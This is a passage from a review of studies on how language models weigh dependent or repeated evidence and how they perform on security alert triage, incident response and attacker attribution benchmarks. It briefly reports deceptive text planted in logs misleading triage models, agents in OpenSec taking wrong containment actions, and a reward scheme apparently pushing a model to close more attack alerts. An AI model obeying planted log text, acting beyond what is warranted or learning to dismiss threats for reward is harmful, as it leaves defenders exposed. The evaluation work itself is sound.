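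Training can improve both steps. In "Bayesian teaching", Qiu and colleagues train language models on the predictions of an optimal Bayesian program. According to Atwell and colleagues, Qiu's group found that models' updates departed further from Bayes' rule than people's did, and that the training also seemed to help on other tasks. However, Sun and colleagues found that rewarding a model for accurate probabilities improved its probabilities but not necessarily its decisions, and that rewarding it for good decisions did not improve its probabilities. Training on both improved both, as long as later questions had the same format as the training questions.

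### Six reports from two sources

The earlier table on six agreeing reports used exact values from Shao and colleagues, who calculated them to test language models. Their experiment consists of 2,976 small puzzles, which they call worlds. Each world has three reports from each of two sources, as in that table, and a base rate of 25%, 50% or 75%.

The worlds are split among the table's four levels of dependence, from 0 (independent reports) to 1 (exact copies), with 744 at each. The prompt gives the base rate, the reliability, the dependence and the source of every report, so a model only has to combine them.

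Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, both with low reasoning effort, gave answers within 0.001 of the correct probability in 2,974 and 2,975 of the 2,976 worlds, respectively. Claude Haiku 5.5, with its thinking mode off, gave repeated evidence too much weight. Three reports that repeat one source should count as one report, but Haiku counted them as 2.9, so it treated a likelihood ratio of 1.9 as if it were about 6. GPT-6 Luna, with no reasoning, mostly gave the evidence too little weight, and 1,578 of its 2,972 valid answers were simply the base rate. Since the two weaker models also had reasoning turned off, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the reasoning setting.

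Shao and colleagues then told the models to use only the earliest report from each source and count it once. The table shows the results for the 744 worlds with independent reports. Error is the average squared difference between a model's probability and the correct probability.

| Model | Answers that followed the rule | Error without the instruction | Error with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 744 | less than 0.001 | 0.044 |
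| GPT-6.1 Sol | 744 | less than 0.001 | 0.044 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 727 | 0.014 | 0.043 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 165 | 0.079 | 0.065 |

The two strongest models followed the instruction perfectly and became much less accurate. An error of 0.044 corresponds to a typical gap of about 21 percentage points. The instruction made them discard four of six independent reports. If all six agree and the base rate is 50%, for example, the correct probability is 98%, but the rule gives 78%.

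Luna improved even though it mostly didn't follow the rule. It gave the rule's answer in only one of the 415 worlds where that answer differed from the base rate. The instruction seems to have helped by making Luna rely less on the base rate alone. Opus and Sol followed the rule, but the instruction harmed them, so a team that checked only whether its agent followed the rule would have misjudged the instruction's effect on all three models.

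When the reports only repeated their source, the instruction did not increase error for Opus or Sol, and it cut Haiku's error from 0.031 to 0.001. For Haiku, the instruction went from harmful to helpful somewhere between dependence levels of 0.3 and 0.6.

Less drastic remedies also exist. One rule would take the majority view of each source's three reports instead of the earliest report. With independent reports, its error would be 0.019, less than half that of the count-once rule. Shao and colleagues also tried a note that warned against both over-counting and under-counting but gave no numbers. The note never increased any model's error by more than 0.0002, but when the reports were repeats, it helped Haiku much less than the count-once rule did.

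### Copies, outlets and record boundaries

Shao told the models how the reports were related, but Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) usually left that information out in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*. They showed models news reports containing 80 false claims about invented people, so that no model could draw on background knowledge. The table gives the share of claims each model accepted as true.

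| Model | One report | Three copies, three outlets | Three copies, one outlet | Three outlets, with a note that all copied one story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 0% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 62% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 61% | 0% |

A copy adds no evidence, so every column should match the first if the models know that the reports are copies. The two smaller models were far from this, even with the note. Llama responded to the number of outlets, while phi4 responded to both outlets and repetition. Ten copies persuaded both models less often than three did, so neither was simply counting. The models also accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so the copies made them more credulous but no better at telling true claims from false ones.

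Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected when told in the note that the three reports were copies. It should have treated them as a single report, which it accepted 64% of the time, but its acceptance rate fell to 0%. This was partly because it had to answer "true" or "false". When it could also answer "unsure", it did so for 89% of the claims with one report and for all of them with the note. Security agents that must label every alert malicious or harmless may have the same problem.

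Splitting a document into several records can also increase its influence. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four small open models the same 160 words from a single document, in the same order, as either one record or four. Splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging passages from four separate sources into one record reduced their influence by 9 to 32 points.

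The number of records often mattered more than the amount of text. In seven of eight comparisons, splitting the 160 words into four records had a larger effect than lengthening a single record from 40 words to 160. An AI agent could therefore treat a network scan as more serious when a monitoring system reports it in four alerts instead of one. Larger models may be less sensitive to the number of records, but the experiment did not include any.

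### Noticing a shared source and using it

A model may identify that two reports share a source and still count both as independent evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested this with medical trials, which often produce several publications. For each of three treatments, GPT-5.5 received a report on one trial and two later publications, one from the same trial and one from a different trial. When asked which publication came from a different trial, it answered correctly in all ten attempts per treatment. When asked in a separate prompt to assess the evidence, it counted the later publication from the same trial as independent confirmation in all five attempts per treatment.

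GPT-5.5, by contrast, treated exact repeats and unchanged evidence correctly in all 45 control tests. In two further cases, an instruction to group reports by trial reduced its error rate from four in five to zero in five, and it still gave credit to independent trials. The instruction did not help Qwen3-4B or Gemma-3-4B. These are only a handful of cases, and repeated attempts with the same documents provide little evidence about other documents. But security companies also publish several reports on one intrusion, often with different titles and details, and those reports resemble the trial publications more than exact copies.

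*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) reports a similar gap in how models use a source's track record. In its scenarios, two sources disagree, and one has been right more often in the past. The researchers asked models which source had the better record. In separate prompts, they asked which claim the evidence supported, then swapped the records to see whether the answer changed. They also measured how much it mattered whether reports came from independent evidence. The table gives results for five of the 13 models.

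| Model | Recognised the better record | Effect of swapping the records (points) | Effect of independent evidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 | 55 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 | 27 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | 0.7 |

All five models could identify the more reliable source, but Qwen3.8-27B did not use this information when it chose between the claims, and GPT-6 Sol always changed its answer. Unlike most of the experiments above, this one has no correct answer for the disputed claims. A forced choice also does not measure a model's confidence. GPT-6 Sol would switch every time even if it assigned the better source only a slightly higher probability of being right. If the track record settles every choice, the independence of the evidence cannot change the answer, so the 0.7 in the last column does not show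 that GPT-6 Sol would ignore shared sources when stating a probability.

Telling models how to weigh evidence can make a large difference. For two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, adding a weighting principle to a structured list of the evidence increased the effect of the track records by 39 and 47 points. The models already had the facts but needed a rule for using them. However, the count-once experiment showed that a model may follow such a rule even where the rule is wrong.

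### What a clean puzzle leaves out

In a later, exploratory run, Shao and colleagues withheld the exact figures and described the dependence between threat reports only in words. Opus then matched the full-information answer in 319 of 998 worlds and Sol in 435, whereas both had matched it in all 998 when given the figures. No model could be expected to recover numbers it never received, but security analysts working on real cases almost never have figures such as a dependence of 0.3 between two reports.

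The required output format can also reduce accuracy. In another exploratory run, Shao and colleagues told the models to answer without showing any reasoning. Haiku's nearly exact answers fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. Many triage products show only a verdict and a confidence level, so a test that allows longer answers may overstate how well a model performs in them.

When an agent has to learn probabilities from past alerts, it can also confuse a common warning sign with an informative one. Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, describes this as a second kind of base-rate neglect. The paper presents a theory of human judgment, and its central prediction is still untested, but the arithmetic applies to any record of past cases. Suppose one tag appeared on 24 alerts, 18 of them attacks, and another on 8 alerts, 6 of them attacks. An alert with either tag has a 75% chance of being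 an attack, but an agent that counts only the attacks will think the first tag is three times as good a sign.

The puzzles also list the possible answers in advance. Shao's worlds have two, and the protein puzzle has eight. An agent that searches a catalogue of hacking groups must allow for chance matches and for groups missing from the catalogue. A high score on these puzzles does not show that an agent can do either.

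Reports outside experiments may also lack source labels. Metales and colleagues built a standard copy detector that compares short sequences of words. It linked 92% of lightly edited news articles to their originals, but none of the 600 versions that three language models had rewritten. An attacker could use language models in the same way to make one false claim look like several independent reports. Under a count-once rule that keeps the earliest report, an attacker who publishes first could decide what a source contributes.

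Finally, a puzzle includes all the relevant evidence, whereas the AI agent in the rebecca.blake case had to decide which logs to search. An agent can apply Bayes' rule correctly to the records it found and still be wrong because it never looked for failed logins.

Shao and colleagues suggest a way to test an instruction without knowing how the reports depend on each other. A security team could run its agent on past alerts with known outcomes, with and without the instruction, and compare the Brier scores. This test needs more cases than the puzzle to give an equally precise result, because an alert correctly given an 8% probability of being an attack will sometimes turn out to be one.

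## Tests on alerts, logs and simulated incidents

Security benchmarks make language models work from logs and alerts instead of prepared reports, and their results seem to conflict. In some tests, models called a great deal of harmless activity an attack. In others, they dismissed roughly a third or more of the real attacks. (All of these tests ask whether there was an attack and leave aside who carried it out.)

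### Harmless logs that looked like attacks

Operating systems can record what each program reads, writes, runs and connects to. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduced AuditBench, a set of 51 scenarios built from such logs. An attack occurs in 36 of them, and the other 15 contain only harmless activity, such as installing software or reading email. The alert-triage task used 10 of the attack scenarios and all 15 harmless ones, so 40% of its scenarios contained an attack.

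Many logs were too long for a model to read at once, so the researchers condensed them, split them into blocks of 400 lines and had the model judge each block separately.

| Model | Attack scenarios caught | Harmless blocks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7 of 10 | 12 of 166 (7%) |
| GPT-5 | 10 of 10 | 15 of 166 (9%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10 of 10 | 24 of 166 (14%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 10 | 133 of 166 (80%) |
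| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 of 10 | 134 of 166 (81%) |

The two columns use different units, so dividing one rate by the other does not give a likelihood ratio. A model earned credit for an attack scenario if it flagged any block in that scenario, but each harmless block it flagged counted as a separate false alarm.

This scoring also makes it easy for a model that flags many blocks to catch every attack. Five of the attack scenarios come from a public dataset released by DARPA, the US defence research agency, and have three to seven blocks each. Flagging blocks at random, at the rate Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged harmless ones, would catch all five about 99% of the time. GPT-5 flagged only 8% of the harmless blocks in that dataset. Random flagging at that rate would catch all five less than 1% of the time, so GPT-5's perfect detection is much better evidence of skill.

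Even GPT-5's error rate could create a lot of work for analysts. The ten harmless DARPA scenarios have between 3 and 28 blocks each. If GPT-5's 12 false alarms were spread randomly across those blocks, about six of the ten scenarios would contain at least one, though fewer would if the alarms clustered.

To find out why models raised false alarms, Anand and colleagues read the explanations for the 19 false alarms shared by at least four of the five models. In 18 of them, the models relied heavily on names. GPT-5 mini, for example, took files called "invis.vbs" and "login_keys_64bit.bat" as signs of password theft, and two models treated a scheduled task called "clear_logs" as evidence of a cover-up. In 17 of the 19, the models also pointed to the sequence of events, such as one program starting another. Administrators clear logs too, and the models said little about how often, so their reasoning,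 like the Strategist's argument about rebecca.blake, covers only half of the likelihood ratio.

Four of the 19 involved actions that were hard to judge without knowing the organisation, such as switching off a system integrity check. Most other errors were not widely shared, with 350 false alarms each coming from only one or two models. Anand and colleagues therefore suggest that combining several models could reduce false alarms.

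The models flagged less activity when they had to find a specific action. They found between 1 and 7 of the 19 connections an attacker used to move from one computer to another in the DARPA logs. GPT-5 found one and raised only three false alarms. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini each found both cases of data theft in the same dataset without a false alarm. A model can therefore flag too much on one task and miss most of the attacks on another, even with logs from the same source.

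### Weighing missed attacks against false alarms

A test with both attacks and harmless cases needs a way to weigh missed attacks against false alarms. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon Web Services, weights missed attacks much more heavily. The researchers took 129 incident patterns from the company's anonymised security records, replayed them in cloud accounts and varied the details to produce 794 cases, of which 475 (60%) were attacks.

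Amazon's own investigation agent detected 97.1% of the attacks and correctly dismissed 73.4% of the harmless cases, though the study's figures for each type of alert imply a dismissal rate closer to 69%. The agent did worst on harmless alerts about malicious files, dismissing fewer than half of them. Begimher and colleagues attribute this weakness to a lack of records about what happened inside each machine.

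They combined the two rates into a score that gives detection nine times the weight of dismissal:

score = 10 × detection × dismissal ÷ (9 × dismissal + detection)

(The paper's printed formula swaps the two rates in the denominator, but the reported score of 0.94 fits the version here.) The paper gives two reasons for the weighting. The first is that a missed attack can leave an intruder with continued access, whereas a false alarm only wastes an analyst's time. The second is that an agent that dismisses a real attack has probably reasoned superficially or made something up, while one that raises a false alarm has usually been cautious. The AuditBench explanations count against the second reason, because flagging a file for its name is also superficial.

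The ninefold weight applies to rates, not individual cases, so its practical meaning is easy to misread. A hypothetical rival agent that detects 90% of attacks and dismisses 95% of harmless cases would score 0.905, lower than the Amazon agent. But if both agents handled 1,000 alerts, of which 10 were attacks, the Amazon agent would catch 9.7 attacks on average and raise 263 false alarms, while the rival would catch 9 and raise about 50. The Amazon agent is the better choice only if missing an attack is at least 300 times as bad as investigating a false alarm. That may be true of a serious breach, but a team couldn't tell from the score, which doesn't depend on how rare attacks are.

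Begimher and colleagues estimate that experienced analysts detect 85% to 90% of attacks and dismiss 70% to 80% of false alarms. These figures come from operational records, so they do not show how analysts would have done on the same 794 cases. An agent can also reach a correct verdict without a complete investigation. In the attack cases, the agent reported only 42% of the facts that experts thought it should have discovered beyond the alert.

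### Wrong actions during a real attack

Some agents can both judge an incident and respond to it. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models on 40 simulated incidents each. In the simulation, an attacker sends a deceptive email, steals a password, moves to other machines and tries to take data. The agent has 15 steps to search logs, read emails and contain the attack by isolating a computer, blocking a web domain or resetting a user's account.

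| Model | Acted at all | At least one wrong action | Wrong action, as a share of incidents where it acted | Average step of first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 10.6 |

Barnes calls the figure in the third column, which runs from 45% to 82.5%, the "false positive rate". It differs from the usual false-positive rate, which is measured on harmless cases, because every incident in this test contains a real attack. An agent that correctly isolates the hacked computer but also blocks a harmless website adds as much to the figure as one that gets everything wrong.

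All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but about 30% of their actions were wrong (roughly 0.43 wrong actions for each correct one). That error rate is a serious problem if an action takes a working server offline. The models looked up trusted evidence about the target before only 38% to 54% of their actions.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest share of incidents with a wrong action, but the fourth column, calculated from the other two percentages, shows that when it did act, it made a mistake about as often as the others. Much of its advantage came from taking no action in 15 of the 40 incidents, all of which were real attacks, and OpenSec's scoring has no penalty for that.

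Barnes describes three of the models as "partially calibrated" and GPT-5.2 as "uncalibrated". These labels refer to restraint, since the test did not compare stated probabilities with outcomes. The figures are imprecise because each model was tested on 40 incidents. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 95% interval around 45% runs from about 31% to 60%. The developers have since replaced all four models, so the results may not apply to current ones.

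### Real attacks that triage closed

Tsegai and colleagues found the opposite error when they gave GPT-4.1 their main sample of 1,247 alerts, of which 225 (18%) came from attacks. They tried five common procedures, from a single pass through the evidence to repeated investigations and self-review. Depending on the procedure, the model dismissed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts.

Empty searches explain part of this. In one procedure, where the model alternates between searching and reasoning, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned records. Finding nothing is very weak evidence if the model searched for the wrong address or hour.

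The three-role procedure from the rebecca.blake investigation treats a search that finds nothing as a gap to fill. The Judge can dismiss an alert only with positive evidence of a harmless cause or after a sufficiently complete investigation. The procedure missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and wrongly escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones.

The alerts in this sample were easier to separate than those in a typical queue. Two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. The models had no list of rules to escalate, so the test still shows whether they could recognise a scan from the surrounding logs. It gives little information about how well they can tell attacks from harmless events that set off the same rule.

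*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) uses harmless activity that is harder to distinguish from attacks, including emergency repairs and nightly backups. Its simulated company has 200 employees and 35 kinds of log. Conventional detectors score events and combine related signals into alerts. A language model then reads each alert, up to 25 of the underlying events, and information about the people and devices involved. If it answers "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7, the alert closes.

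In one two-day run, the detectors found 39 of 73 attacks and raised 114 alerts, of which 57% were real. The table shows the results when two Gemini models triaged the alerts.

| | No triage | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms per day | 32.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Alerts showing an attack that the model closed | – | 31 of 59 | 21 of 59 |
| Detected attacks left with no alert | – | 17 of 39 (44%) | 12 of 39 (31%) |

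Both models removed about 90% of the false alarms from the analysts' queue, which would save a great deal of work. But they also removed every alert for 31% to 44% of the detected attacks. The last row matters most for security because one attack can raise several alerts, and analysts may still find it if one stays open.

The models' stated confidence offered limited protection. Canale reports Brier scores of 0.25 and 0.18 for the two models' confidence, while always answering 0.5 would score 0.25. In one variant, Flash-Lite could close an alert only if its confidence was at least 0.9 and the detectors' risk score was below 0.9. This recovered 6 of the 17 lost attacks but added 4.6 false alarms a day.

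### A fixed policy and real logs

Canale then built a complete system in which a fixed policy limits which alerts the language model may close. Some rare and severe signals, and any alert with a risk score of at least 0.9, go straight to analysts. Gemini 4 reads the rest and can close an alert only if it labels it benign with a confidence of at least 0.9. The system also uses better detectors, which link evidence across the accounts, devices and services involved.

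Over three simulated periods, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks. The policy guaranteed that 102 of these would reach analysts, so only 25 depended on Gemini 4's verdicts. All 25 reached analysts, and Gemini 4 cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. It also closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open.

Gemini 4 lost none of the 25 attacks that depended on it in the first three periods, but lost 4 of 23 in three new periods generated after Canale had fixed the design. Across all six periods, it lost 4 of 48, or 8%. The policy therefore seems to help mainly by limiting how many attacks the model can lose. That limit also matters when attackers plant deceptive text in the logs, which misled models in both Canale's simulation and OpenSec.

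No triage policy can catch attacks that the detectors missed. The system detected 113 of the 128 attacks (88%) whose types Canale had used to tune its rules, but only 14 of the 81 others (17%). The simulation also has unusually complete logs and about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real company of 200 people would face.

The detectors did much worse on real logs. Canale ran them on 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include attacks by a red team (testers who imitate intruders). The detectors found the red team's activity only once, even when allowed up to 100 false alarms a day. On real activity records from a DARPA exercise, one detector found all three labelled attacks but raised 109 false alarms a day. None found any attack when limited to ten false alarms a day. These results concern the detectors that feed the language model, so they do not show how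 well Gemini 4 would triage alerts from real logs.

### What a flag is worth when attacks are rare

Most of these tests contain far more attacks than a real alert queue. Chudasama, Palmieri and colleagues (2026) illustrate the effect in a very small study, *When "Benign" Is Unverified*. They tested a graph neural network, which learns from linked items, on copies of Windows computers' memory. It is not a language model, but the same arithmetic applies.

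The network produced a definite classification for 41 memory copies. It flagged 11 of the 25 infected copies, a recall of 0.44, and 5 of the 16 supposedly clean ones, a false-positive rate of 0.3125. The likelihood ratio (LR) of a flag is therefore 0.44 ÷ 0.3125, or 1.41. The prior odds of infection in the test set are 25 to 16. Multiplying them by the LR gives odds of 11 to 5 for a flagged copy, so 69% of the flagged copies are infected.

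Now suppose only one computer in a hundred is infected. The prior odds are 1 to 99 and the posterior odds are 1.41 to 99, so the precision falls to 1.4%, or about 70 false alarms for each infection found. At this base rate, a flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if its LR is above 99.

The sample is too small to establish even the likelihood ratio of 1.41. The 95% intervals run from 24% to 65% for recall and from 11% to 59% for the false-positive rate. Combining the extremes gives likelihood ratios from about 0.4 to 6, so a flag from this network might be evidence against infection.

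Nobody has verified that the copies labelled clean are clean, either. The labels come from the folders where the dataset's makers stored the copies, and a set of simple rules flagged every copy labelled clean. Chudasama and colleagues stress that this does not show the copies were infected, since ordinary security software can trigger the same rules. But if some were infected, the network's true error rates would differ from the reported ones.

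The same calculation is possible for some of the other tests. In the table, "flagged" means the system escalated the alert or left it open.

| System | Attacks flagged | Harmless cases flagged | LR | Precision in the test | Precision if 1 case in 100 is an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, single pass (Tsegai and colleagues) | 60% | 0.1% | 609 | 99% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1, three roles (Tsegai and colleagues) | 97% | 1.2% | 83 | 95% | 45% |
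| Gemini 4, no fixed policy (Canale) | 64% | 10% | 6.3 | 88% | 6% |
| Amazon's agent (Begimher and colleagues) | 97% | 27% | 3.6 | 84% | 3.5% |
| Graph neural network (Chudasama and colleagues) | 44% | 31% | 1.4 | 69% | 1.4% |

Precision ranges from 69% to 99% in the tests but from 1.4% to 86% at the lower base rate, so the high share of attacks in the tests hides large differences between the systems. The last column assumes that harmless cases elsewhere resemble those in the test, which is doubtful for the first two rows because the rule that triggered an alert is almost enough to tell whether it is an attack. The precision in the first row is also based on a single false alarm, and that system missed 40% of the attack alerts.

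### Confidence in generated code

Security teams also use language models to write code, and the models can be overconfident that their code is secure. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, gave GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next 100 programming tasks that invite security flaws. They ran and attacked each program, then compared the result with the model's stated confidence that the program was secure. Only 5% to 17% of the programs passed, and expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.25 to 0.46. In 18% to 38% of all cases, the model gave a confidence of at least 0.8 to a program that failed, though a second analysis in the same paper puts this share at 9% to 17%. The share rose to between 70% and 83% when the models had to repair known flaws in larger projects.

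Part of this gap arises because the researchers told the models to assume the code worked when estimating whether it was secure, but then counted code that did not work as insecure. A model could therefore have answered the question correctly and still looked overconfident. The first two models are also old. Siddiq and colleagues then chose programs for repair using trained calibrators, which adjust confidence figures using cases with known answers. The repairs fixed few flaws and often broke working code.

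### Why some tests show suspicion and others dismissal

Differences in instructions can push the same model towards false alarms or missed attacks. Tsegai and colleagues showed this with two of their five procedures, both run with GPT-4.1 on the same alerts. In one, the model criticised and revised its own verdict, which turned 73 dismissals into escalations and raised false alarms from 8 to 65. In the other, it wrote and answered questions to check its verdict, which turned 79 escalations into dismissals and cut the number of attack alerts caught from 121 to 67. Both procedures made the verdicts less accurate overall.

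Anand and colleagues also compared two sets of instructions, the second of which described attacks more precisely and warned about common causes of false alarms. The second set greatly reduced false alarms when models looked for data theft. For triage, it helped Llama 4 Maverick but made Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly worse. Instructions may also have contributed to the results in OpenSec, where the prompt listed every containment tool and gave usage examples.

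Filtering events before they reach the model is a less convincing explanation. Canale's models received only alerts that had already passed through detectors, while the AuditBench models mostly received ordinary stretches of log. Filtering leaves the harmless cases that look most like attacks, so Canale's test should have produced more false alarms, but it produced fewer.

But filtering does affect how many attacks reach analysts. In one simulated period, the system with Gemini 4 kept 37% of all attacks when simpler detectors fed it and 67% when the better ones did, with the same number of false alarms. The information supplied with each alert may also matter. Canale's models had records of who owned a device or service, but the AuditBench models had nothing comparable with which to look up who had created "login_keys_64bit.bat".

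The share of attacks strongly affects precision, but it probably does not explain the conflict over error rates either. Attacks made up 18% of the alerts in the test where GPT-4.1 dismissed too many, 57% in the test where the Gemini models closed too many, and 40% of the AuditBench triage scenarios, where the models were too suspicious. If a high share made models suspicious, Canale's Gemini models should have been the most suspicious of the three groups. The models also judged alerts or blocks one at a time, so they had little chance to learn how common attacks were. The three-role procedure caught 97% of the attack alerts when they made up 18% of the sample and 95% when they made up 6% of a second sample.

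Part of the apparent disagreement comes from scoring. AuditBench counts every harmless block that a model flags, and OpenSec counts any incident with at least one mistake. Both methods make models look more suspicious than a count of alerts or actions would. Counting missed alerts, however, can make models look too dismissive. In Tsegai and colleagues' sample, 126 of the 225 attack alerts came from attempts to guess the names of web directories, and an analyst who received only a few of them would still learn of the scan. Nearly all the attack alerts there came from scans, so a model that dismissed one may have been right that nobody had broken in. Canale's count of attacks left with no alert avoids the problem of repeated alerts from the same scan, and the loss is still high, at 31% to 44%.

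Scoring rules can also change a model's behaviour if developers train the model on them. Canale trained a small model with a reward of 1 point for closing a false alarm and −1 for closing a real attack. Sending an attack to an analyst earned half a point, and sending a false alarm earned nothing. Under these rules, closing an alert scores higher on average than sending it to an analyst whenever the probability of an attack is below 40%. Before training, the model closed 36% of alerts about unfamiliar types of attack. After training, the figure was between 43% and 86% across six separate runs. Canale suspects that the reward caused the increase but could not test this directly.

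Results vary widely between models, with no clear trend from older to newer ones. Tsegai and colleagues ran the three-role procedure with several open models on 300 alerts, 54 of them from attacks. Gemma 4 31B caught all 54 but raised about 31 false alarms. GPT-OSS 120B raised about 5 false alarms but missed 21 of the attack alerts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both date from 2025, but in separate tests GPT-4.1 dismissed too many attacks and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged too much harmless activity. Gemini 4 was far more willing than Gemini 2.5 Pro to call something harmless, but their tests used different data, instructions and scoring.

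Comparisons within one test are therefore the most reliable. They show that changing either the instructions or the model can reverse the direction of the errors. Comparisons between tests cannot rank the systems or separate the effect of a newer model from that of easier alerts. Running Gemini 4 on the AuditBench logs, or GPT-5 on Canale's alerts, would help to do both. Such an experiment should also record a probability for each alert, because Canale's is the only alert-triage test of language models covered here that reports how well stated confidence matched the outcomes. There is much more evidence about which errors these systems make than about whether their stated confidence is accurate.

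## Tests of attributing attacks to named groups

Most tests check a model's answer about who carried out an attack against a security company's published report, so a high score mainly shows that the model agrees with published attributions.

### What counts as a correct name

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby et al., 2026) audited eight security benchmarks, two of which ask models to name an attacker. In a sample question from one of these two, CTI-Bench, a placeholder replaces the group's name in a report on a phishing campaign with an Indian Army recruitment theme. Llama 3.3 answered "Transparent Tribe", but the published answer was "SideCopy". CTI-Bench has two scoring rules, and its makers did not designate either as the main one. Llama's answer is wrong under the strict rule but earns credit as plausible under the lenient one, because the benchmark lists the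 two groups as related.

| Model | CTI-Bench, strict | CTI-Bench, with credit for plausible answers | AthenaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 94% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 86% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 70% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 32% | 62% | 14% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20% | 26% | 7% |
| RedSage-Qwen3 8B | 12% | 20% | 21% |

GPT-5.4's accuracy is therefore 74%, 86% or 33%, depending on the test and the scoring rule. Credit for plausible answers explains only 12 of the 53 points between the highest and lowest figures. The other 41 points are the difference between two strict scores, so they must have another cause, such as harder questions or a different treatment of aliases. The models also rank differently on the two tests. Gemma 4 beats RedSage-Qwen3 on CTI-Bench but scores a third as high as RedSage-Qwen3 on AthenaBench.

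Small samples and formatting problems also make these scores uncertain. CTI-Bench has only 50 attribution questions, so the 95% confidence interval for a score of 74% runs from about 60% to 84%. Berriche and colleagues found that formatting problems alone could lower a model's score on other tasks by more than 80 points, so Llama 3.3 may have recognised some of the groups in AthenaBench despite scoring 0%.

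Aliases can make a score too low or too high. Security companies choose their own names for groups, so APT28 is also known as Fancy Bear, Pawn Storm, Sofacy and Strontium. A scorer that misses an alias marks a correct answer wrong. In one check by Qian, recognising aliases raised the precision of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's group names from 39% to 57%. But a scorer that treats two cooperating groups as one gives credit for naming the wrong group.

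Published lists of aliases disagree about which names refer to the same group. In *The CTI Echo Chamber*, Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues (2026) collected 13,308 threat reports and accepted a pair of aliases only if it appeared in at least three of five lists. Requiring all five would have left very few pairs, and requiring only one would have let in errors. Their rule merged 205 names into 49 groups.

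Using published reports as questions can also inflate scores. The original report may have been in a model's training data, in which case filling in the blank tests the model's memory. Even if the report is new, its author usually knew or suspected the culprit when choosing which details to include, whereas an analyst starting an investigation has raw logs and files, many of them irrelevant.

Finally, every question has a named group as its answer. Berriche and colleagues describe giving credit for exact names, aliases and related groups, but not for answering "unknown actor". If a wrong name loses no points, a model should always guess, however weak the evidence. If instead a correct name earned one point, "unknown" earned zero and a wrong name lost three points, naming a group would raise the expected score only when the probability of being right exceeded 75%.

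Security companies often don't name the attacker. In *A different cup of TI?*, Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020) examined reports that two leading threat intelligence vendors sold to customers between 2013 and 2018. Only 35% of the reports were labeled with a specific group. Some of the others may have covered general trends rather than one attacker, but a test in which the right answer is always a name still differs from this work.

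### Top-one and top-two accuracy

Some tests count an attribution as correct if either of the system's top two guesses is right. In *AURA*, Rani and Shukla (2025) built an attribution system from several language-model agents and a library of 2,199 threat reports. They set aside another 30 reports for testing. GPT-4o first reduced each test report to a structured list of techniques, malware, tools, network addresses and dates. The system then searched the library for similar passages, and a language model named the two most likely groups and explained its choice.

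With GPT-4o making the final decision, the system's first answer named the correct group for 19 of the 30 reports (63.3%), and one of its first two answers was correct for 22 (73.3%). The MITRE ATT&CK catalogue lists more than 150 groups, so random guessing would do far worse. The system identified the country behind the group more often, with 86.7% accuracy for its first answer and 93.3% for its first two. Countries are easier to identify because there are fewer of them and several groups share each one.

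These percentages count an answer as correct if it appeared in any of three runs, so an analyst who runs the system once should expect lower accuracy. Single-run accuracy could be anywhere from 21%, if each success came from just one run in three, to 63%, if the model gave the same answer every time. If the runs were independent and all the cases equally hard, it would be about 28%, because 1 − (1 − 0.28)³ is roughly 0.63. The sample is also small, so the 95% interval around 19 out of 30 is wide, from 46% to 78%.

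The lists of evidence also contained labels that earlier analysts had supplied. In Rani and Shukla's case study, the list included Crimson RAT, a program already associated with APT36, the correct answer. Recognising that connection is useful, but someone first had to identify the program. The test therefore measures how well the system matches a finished report to older ones.

AURA did not give probabilities for the groups it named, so its results cannot show whether it was calibrated. Its explanations are a poor substitute for probabilities. Rani and Shukla had GPT-4o rate them, and the average scores were 8.9 out of 10 for fluency and 8.6 for informativeness. The prompt included the explanation but not the evidence or the correct answer, so a well-written case for the wrong group could score just as highly.

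### Confidence in names taken from reports

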